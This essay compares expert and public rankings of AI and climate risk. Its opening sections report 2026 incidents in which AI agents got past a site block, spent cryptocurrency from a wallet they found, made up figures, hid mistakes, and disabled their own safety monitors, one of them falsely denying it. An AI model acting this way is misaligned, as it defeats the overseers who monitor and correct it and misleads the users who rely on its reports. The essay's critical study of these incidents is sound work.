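*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 19 cases happened in May or June 2026 and that OpenAI found several of them only months later. In one case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. In another, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet it had found, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (IT-Online, 2026) describes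 a model that used someone's exposed access key to look for a county's earnings figures, didn't find them and made them up.

These cases are relevant to unintended goals and, modestly, to the ability to act in the world. A few are also relevant to oversight. While OpenAI was training its model GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies wrote themselves instructions to hide their mistakes from users. An AI system whose job was to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports. But a model that downloads hospital statistics gains no lasting power over anyone, and none of this harm was global.

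The number 19 also doesn't measure how common such behaviour is. OpenAI itself warned of this, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, and nobody has published the number of tasks that went well over the same months. Anthropic also said in July that its models had hacked three organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. A company may have more published cases because it looks harder for them.

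### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes the two cases from October that bear most directly on resistance to oversight. A researcher had told one agent not to post messages on the workplace chat service while searching it, and the agent came to treat this instruction as a reason to suppress automatic safety alerts. The monitor went on recording problems, but no human received the alerts. The other agent was copying software from an example and removed the monitor to match the example. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

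Both agents had considered whether the monitoring should stay on, but after disabling it they only carried on with the job. An agent planning to take power would disable its monitor, but so would one that copies an example too faithfully. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

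### Over-persistence, faulty tests or something worse

Several facts support the milder explanations. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July test, and those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the test gave them no good way to do so. OpenAI had also left out most of the safeguards it gives its customers. It later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the customer version's instructions and surrounding software. Training had made matters worse by rewarding some earlier cheating.

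For *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline and tested five current models on them. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, but in at most 1% when the researchers removed the cause blamed in the report, such as a test that shared a database with the live website. In the 164 harmful runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent never mentioned the danger before acting. Their wider catalogue includes 72 incidents that did real-world harm, and in 62 of those there was no attacker and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task.

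The finding fits the July breach less well, because many of those agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds but went ahead. Wang and colleagues reproduced the start of the breach but could not reproduce the escape that followed. When they gave agents an unsolvable task and a configuration that listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents that got stuck asked for help on it, and others did so despite a rule against messaging. Of the 12 incidents that no model reproduced, three were also escapes from tests, so the method works worst on the cases closest to loss of control.

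The worrying explanation is that models have a general tendency to evade oversight, which would persist in better-designed tests. OpenAI plans experiments to check this. Suppose it gives 100 agents a copying job in which a safety monitor is in the way, and another 100 the same job with a harmless timer in its place. If 30 agents remove the monitor and 30 remove the timer, they are copying too literally. If 30 remove the monitor but only five remove the timer, they are treating oversight differently from other obstacles. OpenAI also plans to rerun agents from the moment of decision and examine the models' internal workings.

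The false denial is weaker evidence than it seems. In Wang and colleagues' study, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and most of those runs had no monitor to evade.

Outsiders cannot yet do the most useful tests on the main model behind the July breach. Wijk and colleagues could not run it, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigators also had too many records to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5% of the attacking agents, and could not rule out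 that it had misled them. This is a small example of the reliance on AI to check AI that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Even if the milder explanations are right, they do not refute the misalignment argument, because it does not require malice. An agent that will not give up a task is pursuing a goal further than its makers intended. But the milder explanations would make the problem easier to fix. A company can repair a faulty test or reward agents for stopping, while a general tendency to evade oversight might only become harder to see.

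### Warnings from inside the industry

In September 2026 several AI researchers warned the public in unusually blunt terms. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and was resigning from Anthropic, warned that both companies were racing to build AI they could not fully control, and wrote that the people building it believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports both warnings, but gives the period for Hubinger's estimate as both "this decade" and "the next decade", so it could end in about 2030 or about 2036. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential AI safety paper with a future founder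 of Anthropic, saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon.

These warnings are the testimony of three people who chose to speak, and each described the danger differently. In a survey, many people answer the same question, including those who put the risk at zero. Hubinger gave a probability of extinction, while Christiano's "meaningful" risk of losing control could mean 2% or 30%. Coxon also warned about control, but was reporting other people's beliefs in saying that AI could kill everyone this decade, and only a survey of those people could confirm that they believe it. If 1,000 researchers work at the leading companies, one would expect three such warnings if very few of them were alarmed, and also if most were but kept quiet.

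The testimony still has value because surveys reach few people at the leading companies, and staff there may have seen models that the public has not. Coxon accused both former employers of playing down how powerful their systems will be, which hardly fits the view of some cynics that the big companies stress the danger to attract regulation that would burden smaller rivals. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also signed an open letter asking the US government to coordinate a global slowdown. Like Coxon, they chose to speak out, so the letter does not show how common their view is.

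### Which surveys could reflect these events

Every main survey had stopped collecting answers before Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July 2026.

| Survey | When people answered | Time until news of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament | June to October 2022 | nearly 4 years |
| AI Impacts, third round | 2023 | at least 2½ years |
| University College London | 20 June to 22 July 2024 | 2 years |
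| AI Impacts, fourth round | December 2024 | about 19 months |
| World Economic Forum | 12 August to 22 September 2025 | 10 months |
| Delphi study | September to November 2025 | about 8 months |
| United Nations | 19 February to 24 April 2026 | 12 weeks |
| LEAP, ninth round | 19 May to 10 June 2026 | 5 weeks |
| AXA | 14 May to 24 June 2026 | 3 weeks |

None of these results can be a reaction to the breach, the published cases, the weakened monitoring or the staff warnings, although some publication dates suggest otherwise. The AXA report that put AI first among emerging risks came out on 13 October, three months after the breach, and AI Impacts published its 10% median in the same month as the staff warnings. OpenAI's agents were already leaving one another messages while the LEAP and AXA respondents were answering, but the public did not know about this.

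The surveys from August 2025 onwards could reflect earlier accidents. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a ban on changes. The Delphi expert who described a coding assistant deleting part of a database may well have been thinking of this incident.

If the World Economic Forum kept to the previous year's calendar, it collected answers for its next report in August and September 2026, during the disclosures and warnings. Its ranking would then be the first large one to reflect them. LEAP could better measure how far the summer's events changed people's views, because it questions the same people repeatedly and could compare each person's answers if it asks about catastrophe again.

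## Why AI and environmental threats change places between rankings

Whether experts rank AI above climate change depends on the question, the period, the list of risks and who answers. The table compares the surveys on these points. For *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, Mandel (2023) collected the figures from the prediction site Metaculus in July 2023.

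| Survey | What respondents did | Period | Respondents | AI | Climate or environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Named the likeliest crisis | 2026 | 1,302 | 8th of 33 | Extreme weather 3rd |
| World Economic Forum | Scored severity from 1 to 7 | Two years | Up to 1,105 | 30th of 33 | Extreme weather 4th |
| World Economic Forum | Scored severity from 1 to 7 | Ten years | Up to 1,105 | 5th of 33 | Extreme weather 1st |
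| United Nations, 2026 survey | Rated likelihood and severity | Timing asked separately | About 1,300 (over 1,100 in the 2024 survey) | 12th of 28 | Climate inaction 1st |
| AXA, experts | Ordered five of 20 risks by impact | Five to ten years | 4,345 | 1st | Climate change 2nd |
| AXA, public | Ordered five of 20 risks by impact | Five to ten years | 24,000 | 2nd | Climate change 1st |
| Metaculus | Gave the chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, has this cause | By 2100 | 160 to 291 per cause | 41% | 5%, including geoengineering |
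| Persuasion Tournament | Gave the chance of human extinction | By 2100 | 169 | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI experts) | No separate estimate |
| LEAP | Gave the chance of a catastrophe | By 2100 | AI experts | About two-thirds of the total risk if AI progress is rapid | No separate estimate |
| Delphi study | Spread points over five levels of harm | 2025 to 2030 | 272 | AI risks only | Only damage done by AI |

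Environmental threats lead in most of the rows about impact over the next ten years or less. The exception is AXA's experts, who put AI first over a short period. AI also leads in the one row about the probability of a global catastrophe from each threat.

### Lists and panels

The World Economic Forum's respondents could not rank climate change first because it was not on their list. The Forum treats it as a "structural force", a long-term shift that can worsen many risks, and lists extreme weather, biodiversity loss and changes to Earth systems as separate risks. These took the top three places over ten years. If the Forum had merged them into one item and it had come first, AI would have been third instead of fifth, without any change in respondents' views.

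AXA lists climate change as a single item, which helps it rank higher because respondents may choose only five risks. AI still came first, but 89% of the experts came from AXA itself and the rest from its professional networks, according to L'ADN's *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années ?* (2026). AXA also changed the panel and the list of risks in 2026, which may explain part of AI's rise from fourth place. Unlike experts worldwide, those in Europe ranked climate change above AI, in second and third place behind geopolitical instability.

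A worldwide score also favours worries that every region shares, and in the United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report* those were environmental.

In the Delphi study, experts ranked the same 24 risks differently depending on the question. Overreliance on AI came eighth when the whole panel named its top concerns, but 20th when experts on that risk rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have voted more for vivid risks outside their own field, or may have cared about something the severity scale did not measure.

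Rankings can also exaggerate small differences. Between the World Economic Forum's two-year and ten-year lists, AI climbed 25 places and biodiversity loss 24, but the Forum reports that the average score for biodiversity loss worsened more than that of any other risk.

### A worked example on a scale from 1 to 7

A single expert with fixed beliefs can rank either risk first. Suppose this expert expects the following over the next ten years, on the Forum's scale:

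| Severity | Extreme weather | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 85% |
| 4 | 0% | 10% |
| 5 | 90% | 0% |
| 6 | 10% | 0% |
| 7 | 0% | 5% |

Extreme weather has a mean severity of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 6 = 5.1, well above the mean for loss of control, which is 0.85 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.05 × 7 = 2.45. But loss of control has a 5% chance of the worst outcome, severity 7, and extreme weather has none, so loss of control ranks higher on that measure.

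The Forum asked for one score per risk, so each expert had to reduce a range of possible outcomes to a single number. Someone who reports the most likely outcome would write 5 for weather and 2 for loss of control. Someone who reports the worst outcome they consider possible would write 6 and 7. If everyone on a panel held these beliefs, loss of control would rank above weather only if more than three-quarters of them reported the worst outcome. At exactly three-quarters, both risks would average 5.75.

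The World Economic Forum asked for the "likely" impact of each risk and averaged the answers, which favours probable outcomes over extreme ones. This suits a survey about pressures companies and governments should expect, but an existential risk is by definition an extreme outcome, and usually an improbable one.

Averaging also treats the step from 6 to 7 as equal to the step from 2 to 3. Suppose, only as an illustration since people could lose control of AI without anyone dying, that level 2 meant 100 deaths, level 4 meant 100,000, level 5 a million, level 6 ten million and level 7 the death of all eight billion people. With the same probabilities, extreme weather would then cause 1.9 million expected deaths and loss of control about 400 million, over 200 times as many. A ranking by mean severity therefore depends on how far apart the levels are, which the 1 to 7 scale does not specify.

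Which measure is better depends on the purpose. An insurer setting aside money for next year's claims needs something like the average, while a government deciding whether to prevent an irreversible disaster needs to know the chance of the worst case, even if it is small.

### Ord's estimates and the case for ranking climate lower

The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known direct comparison in *The Precipice*. These are his estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century, as given in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) and *Extinction of the human species*:

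| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

By Ord's figures, AI is 100 times as likely as climate change to cause an existential catastrophe and makes up about 60% of the total risk. These are his own judgements, offered to show "the right order of magnitude", and Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh, who wrote *Extinction of the human species*, thinks it reasonable to see some guesswork in them. Ord's total is close to the 19% estimated at the 2008 Oxford conference, but the participants there were also guessing.

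The figure for climate change is low because it is hard to kill everyone. A disaster would have to reach people in every kind of environment they inhabit and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. Warming takes decades, which gives people time to move and adapt, and even a much hotter Earth would probably have some habitable regions. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. David Thorstad, who also doubts the arguments about power-seeking AI, thinks Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is too high.

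The same reasoning applies to the Forum's second-ranked risk over ten years, the loss of biodiversity. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a literature review by Kareiva and Carranza, who argue that civilisation would survive unless something as unlikely as the loss of 90% of biodiversity occurred. Pollution, soil erosion and resource depletion could all weaken societies, but ÓhÉigeartaigh finds a direct link to extinction implausible.

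*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* concludes from Ord's figures that delaying superintelligence by a year would lower the total risk if the only other dangers were natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage. That conclusion depends on Ord's climate figure being small.

### The case for taking extreme warming more seriously

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Climate Endgame* that nobody has studied the worst climate outcomes well enough to dismiss them, and they call the possibility of global collapse or extinction through warming "dangerously underexplored". Luke Kemp, the lead author, is also one of the two critics who found the usual definitions of existential risk too vague.

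The 2022 paper "Climate Endgame" argues that reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, pay less attention to warming of 3 °C or more than its likelihood deserves. It attributes this partly to the Paris Agreement, whose targets of 1.5 °C and 2 °C led researchers to concentrate on those temperatures, and partly to climate scientists' habit of avoiding alarm. In 2022 the world was on course for warming of between 2.1 °C and 3.9 °C by 2100.

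Warming could exceed that range for two reasons. First, nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The IPCC's best estimate is 3 °C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide concentration, with a likely range of 2.5 °C to 4 °C, but Kemp and colleagues report an 18% chance that the true figure is above 4.5 °C. The distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that very high values are more probable than very low ones. Second, warming can trigger feedbacks that add to it. Thawing permafrost releases methane, for example, and drought and fire in the Amazon release carbon. In one simulation, certain low clouds broke up at very high concentrations of carbon dioxide, which added about 8 °C.

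Kemp and colleagues give four reasons why severe warming might lead to a global catastrophe:

- Climate change contributed to the collapse or transformation of earlier societies and to all five of the great mass extinctions.
- It could set off other disasters, such as wars between states or the spread of infectious diseases.
- Harvest failures, lost land and economic damage could strike many countries at once and bring down systems that depend on one another, as the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 did on a smaller scale.
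- A damaged climate could prevent people from recovering after some other disaster, such as a nuclear war.

The chance of losing more than a tenth of the maize crop in the four largest producing regions is 7% a year with 2 °C of warming and 86% with 4 °C. By about 2070, with fairly high emissions and population growth, around two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C, compared with about 30 million now, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf Coast. Many of the places that would become this hot are in already fragile states.

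Kemp and colleagues do not estimate the chance of extinction. They define an extinction threat as a "plausible and significant contributor" to the total risk, so climate change could qualify even if something else killed the last survivors.

That definition exposes a weakness in tables like Ord's, which give each cause its own row. If warming strained international relations enough to raise his figures for nuclear war and engineered pandemics by a tenth, it would add about 0.34 percentage points to the total risk, more than three times the 0.1% he gives climate change. Most of the danger from climate change would then be recorded under other headings. Its total contribution would still be less than half a per cent, compared with 10% for AI. Indirect effects could therefore make climate change much more dangerous than Ord's 0.1% implies, but it would still rank below AI unless his figure for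 AI is many times too high.

ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review leaves the dispute over extreme warming unresolved. He takes the IPCC's range of 2.5 °C to 4 °C as a sign that the most catastrophic scenarios have become less likely, but notes that scientists remain uncertain about methane from permafrost and about tipping points, beyond which a change in the Earth's system sustains itself. The simulation in which clouds broke up assumed 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, roughly three times today's concentration, and the researchers who ran it stressed how uncertain it was.

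Most of this disagreement is about emphasis, since both sides use the same estimates of how the climate responds. Those who rank climate change low focus on the likely range and on how hard it would be for climate change to kill everyone. Kemp and colleagues focus on outcomes outside that range and on how societies behave under strain, which no climate model represents well.

### Measured trends and untested arguments

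Climate scientists can check their models against more than a century of temperature records and evidence of past climates in rocks and ice, and their estimates of warming fall within a few degrees of each other. Nobody can check the probability of losing control to AI in this way. The arguments set out earlier rely on reasoning about goals and incentives, analogies with chimpanzees or oil states, and, since 2026, a few incidents, none of which came close to a permanent loss of power.

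The difference in predictability between climate change and AI is smaller for extinction than for warming. Physical models can predict how hot a region will become, but not whether its government will fall, its neighbours will go to war over water or the war will become nuclear. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three obstacles to estimating extinction risks: some events are extremely rare, some have never happened, and some involve several interacting dangers. The second applies mainly to AI and the third to climate change. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can assign objective probabilities to the outcomes of climate change.

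Experts' estimates tend to vary more when the evidence is weaker. Mandel reports that in the Persuasion Tournament, AI experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI varied more than those of superforecasters or of experts in other fields.

Wide disagreement affects rankings in a way that depends on how the organisers summarise the answers. Here are invented estimates of the chance of extinction from five experts on each risk:

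| | Five estimates | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 30% | 1% | 8.2% |
| Climate change | 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.17% |

The median expert estimate of the risk is ten times as high for AI as for climate change, and the mean estimate is nearly 50 times as high. The two most worried AI experts account for the entire difference between these ratios. On the Forum's scale, which stops at 7, a few very worried people have much less effect.

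Opinions that rest on little evidence can also change quickly. L'ADN reports that AI jumped from 14th to fourth place among AXA's experts in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, then stayed there for three years while climate change remained first. Infobae notes that people answered the 2026 survey before the fires and droughts of July and August, and before news of the Hugging Face breach. A new survey could easily rank either risk differently.

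Low confidence is not a reason to ignore a risk. Kemp and colleagues argue that uncertainty about extreme warming should motivate precaution. Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion about AI, using an economic model in which even a low probability of catastrophe justifies spending heavily on safety. Both arguments can be right regardless of which risk ranks first.

### How people perceive the risk from artificial general intelligence

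Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency and York University, combined existing forecasts and opinion data to study how people perceive the risk from artificial general intelligence. He concluded that they see it as a greater danger to humanity's survival than nuclear war or climate change, and that their concern about it was growing fastest.

Mandel has good evidence for his comparison of AI with nuclear war. Superforecasters and specialists in the Persuasion Tournament both thought extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. Mandel also says that the tournament covered climate and that the remaining risks scored even lower, but the organisers published no separate estimate of extinction from climate change. His comparison of AI with climate change therefore depends on Metaculus.

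Metaculus users estimated the chance that a catastrophe, if one occurred, would have a particular cause, not how likely a catastrophe was. They gave 41% for AI, 33% for nuclear war, 27% for biotechnology, 5% for climate change or geoengineering and 3% for nanotechnology. These add up to 109%, before counting natural pandemics or anything else. If each catastrophe has one main cause, some of the figures must be too high, probably because different groups of users answered each question. The gap between AI and climate change is too wide for this error to reverse their order, but 41% is not a reliable measure of AI's share.

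The figure for AI was between 20% and 30% from September 2019 to September 2022, and between 30% and 50% afterwards. The figure for nuclear war changed much less, even though Russia had invaded Ukraine. For climate change, Mandel gives only the July 2023 figure, which isn't enough to show that concern about AI grew faster than concern about climate change, as he claims.

Another of his trends is easy to misread. Between November 2022 and July 2023, forecasters' predicted date for an AI catastrophe moved from 2050 to 2038. The question asked when a catastrophe would happen if one happened this century, so a forecaster who thought one almost impossible could still have answered 2038.

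Mandel also found that experts and the public agreed. The 912 college graduates put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, close to the AI experts' 3%. This is unusual, because people without special training have often feared technologies such as nuclear power much more than experts did. The format may partly explain the agreement, since college graduates who answer in odds instead of per cent can give vastly lower figures. The agreement also does not extend to every question, because in 2026 the public put climate change above AI in AXA's ranking of impact on society. Mandel notes that the two groups could agree and both be wrong.

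### Whether fear of AI distracts from other harms

Some critics think AI has risen too high on the agenda at the expense of more urgent problems. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* examines, urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. A UK House of Lords committee likewise warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from immediate dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee still thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. Such a distraction could affect what individuals worry about or what institutions spend their time and money on.

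Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first part in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the experiments on 1 February, 21 May and 13 June 2024. All participants in the first and third were American, and half of the 3,000 in the second were British.

One group of participants read five news headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various harms, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

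Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause existential disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised the belief that AI could cause those harms by 0.18 points. People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

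One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses tested, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction. Chance is the simplest explanation, though the British participants in the second experiment may also have reacted differently.

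The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But participants could rate every harm highly, just as the Forum's respondents can score every risk 7, while the critics are worried about limited resources, such as front-page space or a regulator's staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but not as an answer to questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can leave documented harms less visible.

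Hoes and Gilardi's published analysis compares harms from AI with one another and does not cover climate change. The World Economic Forum's rankings offer indirect evidence. In its ranking of risks over the next two years, critical change to Earth systems fell seven places from the previous survey, biodiversity loss five and pollution three. AI can hardly have pushed them down, because it ranked 30th. Most of the risks that climbed concerned trade conflict and the economy. Geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places to first, and economic downturn and inflation each rose eight. Among AXA's public respondents, AI rose five places and climate change stayed first.

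These surveys measure what people say about risks, so they cannot show whether governments have moved money or staff from climate policy to AI. Budgets, parliamentary records and research grants would be better evidence. Even if AI safety grants grew while climate grants fell, a researcher would have to check whether the same ministry or foundation made both decisions, since separate funders could have changed priorities for unrelated reasons.
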